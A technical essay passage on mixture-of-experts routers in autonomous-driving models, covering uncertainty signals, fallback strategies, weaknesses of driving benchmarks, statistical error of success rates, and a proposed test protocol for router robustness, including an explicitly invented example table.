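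Pavlitska and colleagues also tested disagreement and found it less reliable than total entropy for calibration. A related measure, the variance between the experts' predictions and the combined one, had the worst calibration of all. But when the researchers added noise, blur and other disturbances to the images, it was the best of the mixture's signals at separating areas the model got right from those it got wrong. The best signal evidently depends on the test. Disagreement also requires running at least two experts, so a top-one design like *GEMINUS* would have to run a second one to use this warning.

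### A detection score of 0.668

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, combines both signals in language models. Its method, CARE, averages routing entropy and expert disagreement over a text and treats a high value as a sign of unfamiliar input. Such detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher value than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.640 for the model's confidence in its answer, 0.651 for routing entropy, and 0.668 for entropy combined with disagreement. In the ablation, the gain over routing entropy came from adding disagreement.

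Even an AUROC of 0.668 would be weak for a car. If the values for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar scenes catches only about 15% of unfamiliar ones. If one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar, only roughly one alarm in 330 comes from an unfamiliar scene. That is tolerable if an alarm only brings in a general expert, but it makes the detector useless for deciding when to stop the car.

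The evidence behind these figures is also shaky. The unfamiliar texts are harder or more ambiguous inputs from familiar subject areas, so they test ambiguity more than novelty. In the paper's table of ordinary benchmarks, one older method, DoRA, beats another, LoRA, by exactly 0.6 points on each of eight benchmarks, with both language models. Separate training runs almost never differ so evenly, so the detection results need independent confirmation.

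### Several routers instead of one

Comparing several routers is another way to estimate doubt. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, trained up to 32 routers alongside the experts and averaged their weights. For a squared error, the loss of the combined prediction $\hat y$ is

$$(\hat y-y)^2=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\hat y^{(l)}-y)^2-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\hat y-\hat y^{(l)})^2,$$

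where $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ the number of routers and $\hat y^{(l)}$ the prediction with router $l$ alone. Suppose one router's weights lead to a target speed of 30 km/h and another's to 10, and the right speed is 0. The individual errors are 900 and 100, with an average of 500. The combined speed is 20, and both routers are 10 away from it, so the last term is 100 and the combined error is 400. This last term doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a car could calculate it while driving and treat a large value as a warning.

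Veselý and Jitaru measured how additional routers affect accuracy in small networks, but didn't test whether disagreement between routers signals uncertainty. They used two image datasets and two sets of numerical data. Additional routers lowered the loss on three of the four tasks, by up to about 10%, with little improvement beyond 16 routers. They judge that the gain probably doesn't justify the additional routers. They validated on a random sample from the same datasets, so the experiment contains no unfamiliar inputs. In driving, AgentMoT has a five-member router. If all members learn from the same recordings and use the same camera, they may well agree even when they are wrong.

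*Variational Routing* (2026) estimates the variation within a single router by replacing its fixed scores with a learned probability distribution, and uses the variance of the routing decision as the warning. The paper reports that this variance detects unfamiliar inputs better than the entropy of the prediction, while adding less than 1% to the computation. One of the method's two versions can become unstable in training unless the designers choose the starting values carefully. The method is for language models, and nobody seems to have tried it on a driving router.

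### Running more experts

CARE also changes how many experts run. It adds experts in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then adds up to two more if their outputs disagree strongly. For the person stepping into the road, a threshold of 0.6 would run only the lane-following expert, 0.8 would add the yielding expert, and only a threshold above 0.9 would add the braking expert. On shifted texts, Saliencro and colleagues report 53.1% accuracy, compared with 50.3% when four experts always run, for the same average amount of computation. They attribute the gain to directing computation to the right inputs, because assigning the number of experts at random did slightly worse than always using four.

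Running additional experts helps only if at least one of them can reduce the uncertainty. In their later paper, Saliencro and colleagues contrast two inputs with equal entropy. An expert that has not yet run could resolve the uncertainty about the first, but the second would be ambiguous to every expert, so running more of them wastes time. The unfamiliar parking garage in the *DeltaForge* tests resembled the second input until the developers added a parking expert.

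VI-MoLE predicts how much error would remain after each additional expert. It runs another expert only if the expected improvement is worth the extra computation, and it declines to answer if too much error would remain. To avoid underestimating the error, it compares its predictions with the actual errors on held-out examples and adds a safety margin. With the margin set for 95% coverage, the true remaining error stays below the adjusted estimate for at least 95% of new inputs, but the proof requires those inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, and inputs from an unfamiliar road don't. The paper's benchmark results are suspiciously regular, as CARE's are. VI-MoLE beats CARE by exactly 0.6 points on all four benchmarks, so the paper is more useful for its argument than for its numbers. A moving car also can't simply decline to answer, because it still needs a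 path for the next few seconds.

### Averaging the experts or assuming the worst

If the router's choice is doubtful, the system can ignore it and use every expert. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, tested two ways of doing this. The first gives all experts equal weight. The second finds the lowest probability that any expert gives each possible answer, then chooses the answer for which this is highest. Suppose three experts give "continue" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05, and each gives the remaining probability to "stop". With equal weights, the average probability for "continue" is 0.58, so the system continues. With the second method, the lowest probabilities are 0.05 for "continue" and 0.10 for "stop", so the system stops.

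Their tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether evidence supports a claim. The shifted test sets contain sentences that break simple patterns in the training data, for instance pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task and data | Router's weights | Equal weights | Worst-case rule |
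|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar | 84.4 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Inference, shifted | 59.4 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| Same meaning, familiar | 91.4 | 89.1 | 83.8 |
| Same meaning, shifted | 34.9 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Evidence, familiar | 87.0 | 87.6 | 85.3 |
| Evidence, shifted | 58.9 | 62.2 | 61.8 |

Both rules improve accuracy on every shifted set, by up to 21 points. On familiar data, the worst-case rule always lowers accuracy, and equal weights usually do. The largest gain brings the model to only 55.7% accuracy on a task with two possible answers.

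Because of this trade-off, the system should override the router only when the data have shifted. Honda and colleagues found a possible signal of shift in how similar the router's weights are across a batch of inputs. In training, a penalty had pushed the router to send different inputs to different experts. When the data shifted, the similarity score rose from 0.017 to 0.633 on the first task and from 0.003 to 0.329 on the second. On the third it fell from 0.136 to 0.082, so an alarm triggered only by a rise would have missed the shift. They also don't know how large a change should count as a threat. The signal would need some adaptation for driving, because it describes a batch rather than a single input and a car's successive camera frames resemble each other even in normal driving.

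Averaging is also a problem in driving because the average of two good paths around a truck can lead straight into it. Equal weights also did badly in the tests of PrismAD and of the detectors with failed sensors. Choosing one complete path by a worst-case score would avoid the truck, but each expert would have to score the other experts' paths, and an overcautious expert could repeatedly stop the car.

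### Handing over to written rules

Engineers can also have a rule-based planner take over when the router is unsure. Jiang and colleagues recommend such a fallback for giving way, and separate driving tools helped AgentMoT in give-way scenes, but neither case tested a switch triggered by routing entropy. With *GEMINUS*'s router, such a switch would have left the overtaking expert in control of most give-way scenes, however good the rule-based planner was.

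| Response to doubt | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use a general expert | Memory for one more expert | The scene is new to the general expert as well |
| Run more experts | More computation in doubtful scenes | No available expert fits, or poor ones dilute a good one |
| Average all experts | Every expert runs | Two good paths combine into a bad one |
| Apply the worst-case rule | Every expert runs | One overcautious expert blocks progress |
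| Hand over to rules | A second planner and a safe way to switch | No rule covers the scene, or the sensors miss the hazard |

A false alarm does more harm under some of these options than others. A general expert may drive a familiar scene almost as well as a specialist, so *GEMINUS* can use one in 6% of cases with little harm. A rule-based planner that brakes hard in 6% of ordinary scenes would be unpleasant and possibly dangerous to the traffic behind. More drastic responses therefore need more accurate warnings than the published detectors provide.

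All five responses share two limits. Changing the weights can't produce a good plan if every expert is wrong and the rules don't cover the scene either. And a confident but wrong router won't trigger any of them. A check on the planned path avoids the second problem because it doesn't depend on the router being unsure. The collision check in Pini and colleagues' planner works this way. It examines every candidate path, regardless of the probability the planner assigns to it, but can only penalise collisions with road users that the perception system has detected.

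## What driving benchmarks show about rare situations

A benchmark can test how well a router works in unfamiliar scenes only if it includes such scenes. The closed-loop results for DriveMoE, GEMINUS and AgentMoT all come from Bench2Drive, where every kind of event in the test also occurs in the training data. Newer benchmarks add obstacles, places or driving errors that a model was not trained on, and on several of them, models without a router have the best published scores.

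### Familiar events on Bench2Drive

*Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) has five test routes for each of its 44 scenario types. The training clips cover the same types, with an average of about 22 clips per type in the set that DriveMoE used. A high score therefore shows that a model can handle the types of difficult events it was trained on, but is much weaker evidence that it can handle new ones.

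The test towns also appear in the training data, which is why *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark. The exact position and traffic can differ from the training clips, so models still have to generalise somewhat. But for a router trained on scenario labels, every test event belongs to a class with a label and an expert, so the benchmark can't show what happens when no expert fits, as in *DeltaForge*'s unfamiliar parking garage.

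The software around the model also affects the score. Bench2Drive's default controller often steers towards a target point on the route instead of following the model's planned steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that it does this in more than half of the frames in some scenarios. When they stopped it from doing so on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed (52.37 and 52.49). A car that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point scored 48.57.

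Such a controller can hide a bad plan from the wrong expert or cancel a swerve planned by the right one. If the ExpertAD tests used the default controller, we can't tell how much of UniAD's score, with or without experts, came from the model's own steering.

Bench2Drive contains one shift between training and test, apparently by accident. The target point is typically 4.94 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but in the test it is roughly ten times as far away and jumps forward by tens of metres. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues brought the spacing closer to the training data, VAD's score on the ten routes rose from 52.49 to 59.32. DriveMoE's camera router uses the next waypoint on the route, so a similar mismatch could affect which camera it selects.

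The comfort score is also flawed, because it counts the seconds in which the car moves smoothly, and a stationary car passes every check. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. VAD's much higher comfort score is therefore poor evidence that it drives more smoothly than DriveMoE.

### The sampling error of a success rate

DriveMoE completed 107 of the 220 routes, or 48.64%. If the routes are independent samples of the situations that interest us, the standard error of this rate is

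$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4864\times 0.5136}{220}}\approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 42% to 55%. For two models with similar success rates on separate sets of 220 routes, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points. A gap of 3.6 points, which is eight routes, could then easily be chance. DriveMoE's lead of 41 routes over its baseline is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for that.

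Results on routes of the same type are unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails at one blocked lane will probably fail at the next. If the correlation between two such results is 0.25, the variance doubles ($1+4\times 0.25=2$), and the standard error of a single rate grows to 4.8 points. Results for single skills are far less certain. Giving way has about ten routes, so a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 15 points even if those routes are independent.

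Comparing two models route by route can reduce the error, since both drive the same 220 routes. Let $b$ be the number of routes that only the first model completes, $c$ the number that only the second completes, and $n$ the total. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Routes that both models complete, or that both fail, add nothing to it. The same gap of eight routes can therefore be fairly convincing or nearly meaningless:

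| Only the first model succeeds | Only the second model succeeds | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 routes | 2 routes | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 25 routes | 17 routes | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 59 routes | 51 routes | 3.6 points | 4.8 points |

The two success rates alone aren't enough to tell which row applies. The same problem affects AgentMoT's lead of nine routes over its best fixed pathway. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) reports paired bootstrap intervals for a different benchmark. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the test scenes at random, keeping both models' results for each scene together, and recalculates the difference each time. On the harder test set, the paper resamples whole groups of related scenes to account for the dependence between them.

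Running the test several times helps in a more limited way. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the routes and a 10% chance on the other half. The variance between routes is 0.16 and the variance between runs on the same route is 0.09, so with $m$ runs the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.09/m}{220}}.$$

The uncertainty in the score falls from 3.4 points with one run to 2.9 with three, but more runs can't bring it below 2.7. Repeating the runs averages out random variation in the traffic, but the result still depends on which 220 routes the designers chose. Repeated runs also don't measure how much the score would change if the engineers retrained the model.

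### Unfamiliar obstacles on paired routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a closed-loop test built around this kind of pairing. It uses the same simulator as Bench2Drive and adds 17 classes of scenario that the standard simulator lacks. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains a familiar event and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The difference in performance between the two routes measures the effect of the change.

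They tested seven learned models, three times each, and a planner with written rules. The rule-based planner and PlanT 2.0 receive the true positions of objects from the simulator, while the others have to detect them. The table shows the four strongest learned models and the rule-based planner:

| Model | Bench2Drive driving score | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
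| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based planner | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across all seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8% of its original value. The rule-based planner, which its developers had extended to cover the new scenarios, shows that nearly all the altered routes are solvable. TransFuser++ has the lowest Bench2Drive score of the five but the highest success rate of the learned models on altered routes, so the Bench2Drive ranking predicts performance in new situations poorly. The drop is less certain for ORION, whose success rate fell by only six points, from 52% to 46%, which could be partly chance with 100 pairs.

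The models coped fairly well when they only had to brake for an unfamiliar object. On those routes, a combined measure of driving score and success rate fell by an average of 7.2% for the four strongest models. It fell by 33.6% when they had to steer around something unfamiliar and by 53.6% when they had to do something they had rarely practised, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. One obstacle was a large wall, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four had driven almost perfectly on the familiar versions of these routes but scored zero with the wall. TransFuser++ failed too, although it has lidar.

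Some failures show which cue a model had learned. TransFuser++ scored 33.15 on the combined measure at ordinary construction sites and zero when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero without the traffic cones, even though it still received the exact position of the obstacle. A router trained on scenario labels could easily learn the same cues, because a sign or a row of cones is enough to distinguish a construction site from the other scenario types in training.

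The paper describes none of the seven models as a mixture of experts, so these results don't measure routing. Critics of routing expect a router to send a scene of a road blocked by a landslide to the lane-following expert. But models without a router also kept following the lane when they should have stopped, so if a mixture of experts drove into the same wall, the collision alone would not show that the router had caused it.

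### What the other tests change

Several benchmarks outside CARLA also contain a stronger shift than Bench2Drive, but they change different things:

| Test | What is difficult or new | Does the model drive? |
|---|---|---|
| InterPlan | Added situations, such as a crash site in the road | Yes, but without camera images |
| NAVSIM v2, hard split | The car's position, heading and speed | Only approximately |
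| Waymo's end-to-end dataset | Rare events selected from real driving | No |
| HUGSIM | Other datasets' streets and cameras, with added vehicles | Yes |
| AlpaSim | The consequences of the model's own actions in reconstructed scenes | Yes |

The hard split of NAVSIM v2 tests how well a model recovers from its own errors. As *MindDrive* (2025) explains, the model first plans from a real recording. The benchmark then generates several camera views around the end of that plan, and the model plans again from each. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the method, varies the car's position, heading and speed in these views. Views closest to where the first plan ended get the most weight. If the first plan scores 0.9 and two later plans score 0.8 and 0.2 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, their weighted average is 0.65 and the final score is $0.9\times 0.65\approx 0.59$.

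This imitates a closed-loop test without running one. The scores explain about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results ($R^2=0.8$), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. The shift for a router comes from the car being off course, which makes the road appear at an unusual angle, even if the scene contains no unusual object or event.

Waymo's dataset, by contrast, contains real, rare events, but its test is open-loop. The benchmark compares the planned path with several paths that people have rated. *SimWAM* (2026) gives a formula for this rater feedback score in which a plan close to a rated path receives a score $S$ based on the ratings, and a plan far from all of them receives $\max(S,4)$. A dangerous plan far from every rated path therefore gets at least 4 points, while a plan close to a badly rated path can get less.

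HUGSIM turns recordings from four datasets into scenes that a model can drive through. The version that *VLG-Drive* (2026) uses has 420 scenarios with added vehicles that react to the car, and the car replans every quarter of a second. Researchers often test models on HUGSIM after training them only on NAVSIM data, so the streets and cameras are new to the models. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that HUGSIM's main score evaluates the predicted path instead of the path the car drove.

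HUGSIM scores from different papers may not be comparable either. The planner DrivoR scores 35.7 in *Driving on Registers* (2026), which uses an earlier set of 345 scenarios, but 28.1 in *MORE* (2026), which uses 436 scenarios and corrected evaluation software. This 7.6-point difference is larger than many of the improvements papers report for new designs.

NVIDIA's AlpaSim also runs closed-loop simulations in reconstructed scenes. It provides scenes for training too, so how unfamiliar the scenes are depends on what the model was trained on.

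### Mixtures of experts and dense models on the same tests

On an undated copy of the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, DriveMoE ranks 13th of 42 with its driving score of 74.22. AlignDrive leads with 89.07. Raw2Drive also ranks slightly above DriveMoE, at 74.36, so on this list DriveMoE's claim to the state of the art doesn't hold for the driving score either. AgentMoT isn't on that list, but its reported 89.70 would put it first. The next table sets mixtures of experts beside strong models without a router:

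| Test | With a router | Without a router |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | AgentMoT 89.70, DriveMoE 74.22, *GEMINUS* 65.39 | HiP-AD 86.77, TransFuser++ 84.21 |
| NAVSIM v1 | PerceptDrive 90.4, D3-MoE 88.2, ARTEMIS 87.0 | DriveZero 94.8 |
| NAVSIM v2, hard split | PerceptDrive 34.5 | DriveZero 51.5 |
| nuPlan, harder scenes | EMoE-Planner 80.12 | DriveRL 89.97 |
| InterPlan | StateTransformer-2 46.03 | PlanTF 30.53 |

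*PerceptDrive* (2026) is a camera-based planner with a semantic, a geometric and a dynamic expert. Its router gives more weight to the geometric expert in turns and to the dynamic expert on straight roads. The experts evidently do different work, since switching one off mainly lowers the part of the score that matches its role. Without the geometric expert, for example, the car stays on the road and in its lane less reliably. On the hard split, however, PerceptDrive scores 17 points lower than *DriveZero* (2026), a planner from the car maker Xiaomi.

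The two planners differ in much more than the router. PerceptDrive uses one front camera and plans a path directly. DriveZero uses four cameras, generates 64 candidate paths and uses a separate network to choose among them. It also learned from DriveRL, a small planner (5.7 million parameters) that learned to drive by trial and error in simulation. Like EMoE-Planner, DriveRL receives the positions of other road users and the map instead of camera images. Its lead on nuPlan may come more from closed-loop training, where it could learn from its own mistakes, than from the lack of a router.

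InterPlan is the exception among the tests with a stronger shift, but PlanTF is an older and much weaker planner than DriveRL. A recent dense model might do much better on InterPlan.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) presents a dense policy with 68 million parameters that trained for less than a day on eight graphics processors. KE:SAI reports that it outperforms the much larger Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 on AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5, the model from which *DeltaForge* starts, has 10 billion parameters, almost 150 times as many. This result doesn't show how *DeltaForge* itself would do, since its published results on unfamiliar data are open-loop. The small policy's 1,800 hours of training data also include about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, so the simulator's world was not entirely new to it.

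KE:SAI credits the training method, which is meant to stop the policy from taking shortcuts. The policy first learns to interpret the images, then to drive without target points, and finally to drive with them. Even in the last stage, training removes each of the three target points with 91% probability, so about three quarters of the examples contain none ($0.91^3\approx 0.75$) and the policy has to keep using the camera. With the same weights, the policy performs about as well as the best comparable policy on each of the six benchmarks that KE:SAI tested. Good results on several benchmarks evidently don't require a router, at least when the training data are this varied.

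### Separating the router from the total score

The difference between a mixture of experts and a dense model has two parts. Let $S_{\text{fixed}}$ be the score of the same mixture when it always uses its best single expert. Then

$$S_{\text{mixture}}-S_{\text{dense}}=(S_{\text{mixture}}-S_{\text{fixed}})+(S_{\text{fixed}}-S_{\text{dense}}).$$

Only the first part measures what choosing experts adds. The second covers everything else, such as cameras, training data and network size.

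AgentMoT scores 5.5 points more than TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive, but its router accounts for only 1.8 of those points, because its best fixed pathway already leads TransFuser++ by 3.7. On NAVSIM, ARTEMIS scores 7.8 points less than DriveZero, though its router improves on its best single expert by 0.8 points. The router's contribution in DriveMoE can't be calculated, because Yang and colleagues report no score for a fixed expert.

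Training data alone can change a total score by more than either router does. *Hidden Biases* reports that TransFuser++ had twice the success rate of the next-best model on Bench2Drive at the time, and attributes part of this to the better driving program that recorded its training data. *DriveZero* gained 5.6 points on the hard split of NAVSIM v2 and 7.2 on HUGSIM when its developers added 237,000 simulated scenes to its training. On the hard split, its score fell by 1.8 points on the original recordings and rose by 8.3 on the off-course views. If the developers had added a router at the same time, the improvement could have looked like proof that experts help a car recover from its mistakes.

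## What evidence would show that expert selection is robust

A test of the router has to change only which expert runs and use scenes that differ from the training data. Several driving studies have carried out parts of such a test, but none appears to have combined them.

### Withholding scenario types

To test whether expert selection is robust, engineers first remove every example of some scenario types from the training data. In Bench2Drive, they might remove all the clips of pedestrian crossings, because the router could still learn the event if half of them remained. They also have to remove similar scenarios, such as pedestrians stepping out between parked cars, or the withheld type will hardly be new to the router.

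What the test measures depends on which parts of the model train on the withheld type:

| Who trains on the withheld type | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| The experts, but not the router | Whether the router finds an expert that is known to suit the scene |
| Nobody, but a related skill remains | Whether the router and the expert both generalise |
| Nobody, and no related skill remains | Whether the router signals doubt when no expert fits |

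The first version isolates the router best and suits models whose router is trained after the experts, such as *DeltaForge* and PrismAD. If the router and experts are trained together, engineers can then freeze the experts and retrain the router without the withheld type.

A single withheld scenario type might be easy, so engineers could divide Bench2Drive's 44 types into 11 groups of four and train the model 11 times, leaving out a different group each time. DriveMoE seems to need at most 200 GPU hours per training run, so all 11 runs would take at most about 2,200 GPU hours, which a car maker could easily afford.

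### Running every expert on every scene

The next step is to run every expert on each test scene and treat the one with the lowest loss as the oracle choice. *DeltaForge* already does this on its training clips, which takes little extra compute because the experts share most of their weights. Doing the same on the test clips would measure the routers' regret (the extra loss compared with the best available expert) and show whether the dynamics router's frequent mismatches did any harm.

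Comparing experts on the scenes they normally receive would not show whether expert selection is robust. In the standard language model that Teng and colleagues tested, the experts with the most traffic had an average loss of 3.176, and those with the least had 3.072. The high-traffic experts may be worse, or they may receive harder text.

Some models have too many expert combinations to test them all. DriveMoE runs three of its six skill experts, which makes 20 possible sets in each layer and 400 across two layers if each layer chooses separately. Engineers can instead test a random sample, as Yoon and colleagues did with language models. The measured regret is then a lower bound, because an untested combination might have done better.

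Random noise can make a router's regret look larger than it is. Suppose six experts are identical, but noise in generating trajectories gives each one's error a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The lowest of the six errors is on average 12.7 centimetres below the mean, so any router would appear to have an average regret of 12.7 centimetres even though its choice makes no difference. Engineers can avoid this by identifying the best expert with one set of random seeds and measuring its loss with another.

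### Restarting from the same simulator state

Every expert receives the same recorded scene in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the experts soon end up in different situations. Suppose the lane-following expert and the braking expert each drive a route from the start. The braking expert is slightly slower and reaches a parked van after a pedestrian has already crossed from behind the van. It avoids a crash by luck, so the comparison does not show which expert would have stopped in time.

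Engineers should let the model drive normally, save the simulation shortly before the event, and restart it from that point once with each expert. The saved state has to include the position and speed of every road user, the traffic lights, the weather, the random numbers that control the traffic, and anything the driving model has stored from earlier frames. Engineers can check the setup by restarting twice with the same expert. If those two runs differ, a difference of that size between two experts can't be attributed to the choice of expert.

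Huang and colleagues' three-second replays for AgentMoT come close to this, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. In a full test, those vehicles have to react, and each run has to continue until the event is over.

How long each expert stays in control also matters. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. The car needs 12.1 metres to stop. If the wrong expert keeps the speed constant for 0.2 seconds before the braking expert takes over, the car travels another 2.8 metres and still stops in time. If the delay is a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. The test should therefore include both brief mistakes and mistakes that last for the whole event.

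### Regret by scenario type

Since an average can hide failures in rare scenes, the results should list, for each scenario type, the average, the mean of the worst 5% of scenes, and the longest run of bad choices. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes similar criteria for machine learning in general. Besides an average failure rate, a requirement may limit the number of successive errors or specify that errors occur equally often across input classes.

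Regret alone can't establish safety, because it measures the router only against the available experts. If all of them drive into a landslide, every choice is equally bad, regret is zero and the car still crashes. For a model that runs one expert at a time, the crash rate has two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\Pr(\text{every expert crashes})+\Pr(\text{the chosen expert crashes, another would not}).$$

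A model's crash rate has two parts, crashes that none of its experts would have avoided and crashes that a different expert would have avoided. Only a better expert can reduce the first part. A better router could reduce the second, which is the regret when the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A report should include both.

The oracle can also be too strict a standard. It chooses with hindsight, so it can select the right expert for an ambulance before any camera has shown it. No router could do that, so some regret is unavoidable. But an oracle that selects single experts can be too lenient, because a good mixture may outperform every one of them, as it did in the detector that Zhang and colleagues tested with failed sensors.

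### Random choices, averages and dense models

Engineers should compare the router's score with the scores from random routing and from the best single expert. The comparison with random routing tests whether the choice of expert matters at all. Random routing should use each expert as often as the router does, which engineers can arrange by shuffling the router's choices among the scenes. Each random choice should last for the whole event, since rapid switching could itself cause harm. Engineers have to pick the best single expert using data separate from the test data.

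A uniform average of the experts shows whether the router's weights improve on equal ones. *DeltaForge* includes something close to this, a model made by averaging the weights of the five specialised versions. It also includes a dense model that trained on the pooled data of all domains. The dense model has 11.1 billion parameters and the mixture 12.5 billion, so the comparison is fairly even. The table gives the error in metres (minADE over five seconds):

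| Domain | Averaged weights | Dense model, pooled data | *DeltaForge*, one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original US and European driving | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| City driving in China | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| City driving in Japan | 2.01 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| Forest trails | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Off-road car | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| European motorway truck | 2.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The router beats the weight-averaged model in every domain and the dense model in five out of six. The exception is the original domain, probably because the dense model trained further on it while the mixture uses the original model unchanged. These are good results for routing, but all six domains were familiar and the test was open-loop. The test also needs random routing, because averaging the weights of very different models can do damage by itself, so a poor result for the average doesn't prove that each wrong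 expert would drive badly on its own.

A dense model of "equal size" can have as many parameters as the whole mixture, or only as many as the mixture uses for one input. The first needs more computation than the mixture and the second has less capacity, so it is best to include both.

### Forcing the wrong expert

Random routing still picks a good expert some of the time, so to measure the damage from mistakes, engineers have to force the model to use a wrong expert from the saved state. The router's second choice represents a plausible mistake, and the expert with the highest loss gives the worst case. Teng and colleagues used experts from the middle of the router's ranking, which fall between the two. If a model routes in every layer, engineers should force wrong choices in all layers at once, since a distribution shift might affect them all.

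If, in a given type of scene, the car crashes no more often with the worst expert than with the best, the experts are interchangeable there. This is reassuring only if crashes are rare with both, because the experts would also be interchangeable if they all failed.

### The same manoeuvre in different conditions

Engineers can then restart the saved scene with fog, darkness, a dirty lens or a camera mounted 20 centimetres higher. The pedestrian still steps out at the same moment and the car still has to brake. The fog shouldn't be so dense that a careful driver would already have slowed down, because that would change the correct manoeuvre.

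A higher crash rate in fog may come from the router or from the experts. To tell which, engineers can record the router's choices in the clear run and impose them in the foggy one. Suppose the car crashes in 5% of clear runs and 20% of foggy ones. If imposing the clear-weather choices lowers the foggy crash rate to 6%, the router caused most of the increase, but if the rate only falls to 19%, the experts caused most of it.

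Engineers can also remove the pedestrian but keep the fog, in which case the router should no longer favour the braking expert. This test is useful because a router that selects the braking expert in all fog would do well in the first test without detecting the pedestrian.

### Whether doubt predicts regret

For each scene, the engineers also record the router's uncertainty, for instance its routing entropy. They use familiar scenes to set an alarm threshold, perhaps one that 1% of those scenes trigger, and count how many of the avoidable crashes in withheld scenes had a warning. The warning has to come early enough to act on, since a car braking from 50 km/h at the rate above takes 1.7 seconds to stop.

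They should repeat the count for scenes in which every expert crashes. Regret is zero there, so a measure that predicts regret perfectly would give no warning, although these are the scenes in which the car most needs to slow down early.

### Results that would favour each view

The three views of routing predict different results in the withheld scenes:

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| The router's choices lead to fewer crashes than random routing, the best fixed expert and the dense model | Routing improves rare driving |
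| The router often crashes where another expert would not have, and the dense model crashes less | The router is a point of failure |
| Crashes are rare, even with wrong experts forced | The exact choice matters little |

Different scenario types may support different views. Within the same model, the choice of expert could be irrelevant for lane following, helpful for merging and dangerous for hidden pedestrians.

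The following results are invented. They describe a model that runs one expert at a time in 10,000 independent scenes, each restarted from a saved state. The engineers withheld the last two scenario types from training. "Accuracy" is how often the router selects the expert named in the scene's skill label, and the other columns count crashes.

| Scenario type (invented data) | Scenes | Accuracy | Router | Oracle | Random routing | Dense model |
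|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 9,000 | 99% | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Merging | 700 | 97% | 9 | 7 | 70 | 14 |
| Pedestrian behind a van | 200 | 40% | 110 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Road blocked by a landslide | 100 | 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All scenes | 10,000 | 97.6% | 224 | 122 | 272 | 179 |

Despite its 97.6% accuracy, the router performs poorly on hidden pedestrians, the withheld scenario type. It crashes in 110 of those 200 scenes, and another expert would have avoided 100 of the crashes. Random routing does better in these scenes. On the two familiar types, the router has 14 crashes, compared with 19 for the dense model and 82 for random routing, so a benchmark without withheld types would support the first view. If the engineers had required avoidable crashes to stay below 1% in every scenario type, the router would fail with 50% on hidden pedestrians, although its average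 over all scenes is only 1.02%.

At the landslide, the router usually selects the labelled expert and its regret is zero, but the car crashes every time because the model has no suitable expert. A limit on the crash rate would detect this failure.

### How many scenes are enough

Suppose the router makes no mistakes in $n$ independent scenes of one type. If its true rate of misrouting were $p$, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=299$,

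$$0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495,$$

which is just under 5%. A clean record in 299 scenes therefore supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 scenes the probability is still slightly above 5%. Lower rates need many more scenes:

| Rate to rule out | Scenes needed without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 scenes if there are no mistakes and 473 if there is one. Bench2Drive has only five routes per scenario type, and a perfect record on five routes rules out only error rates above 45%.

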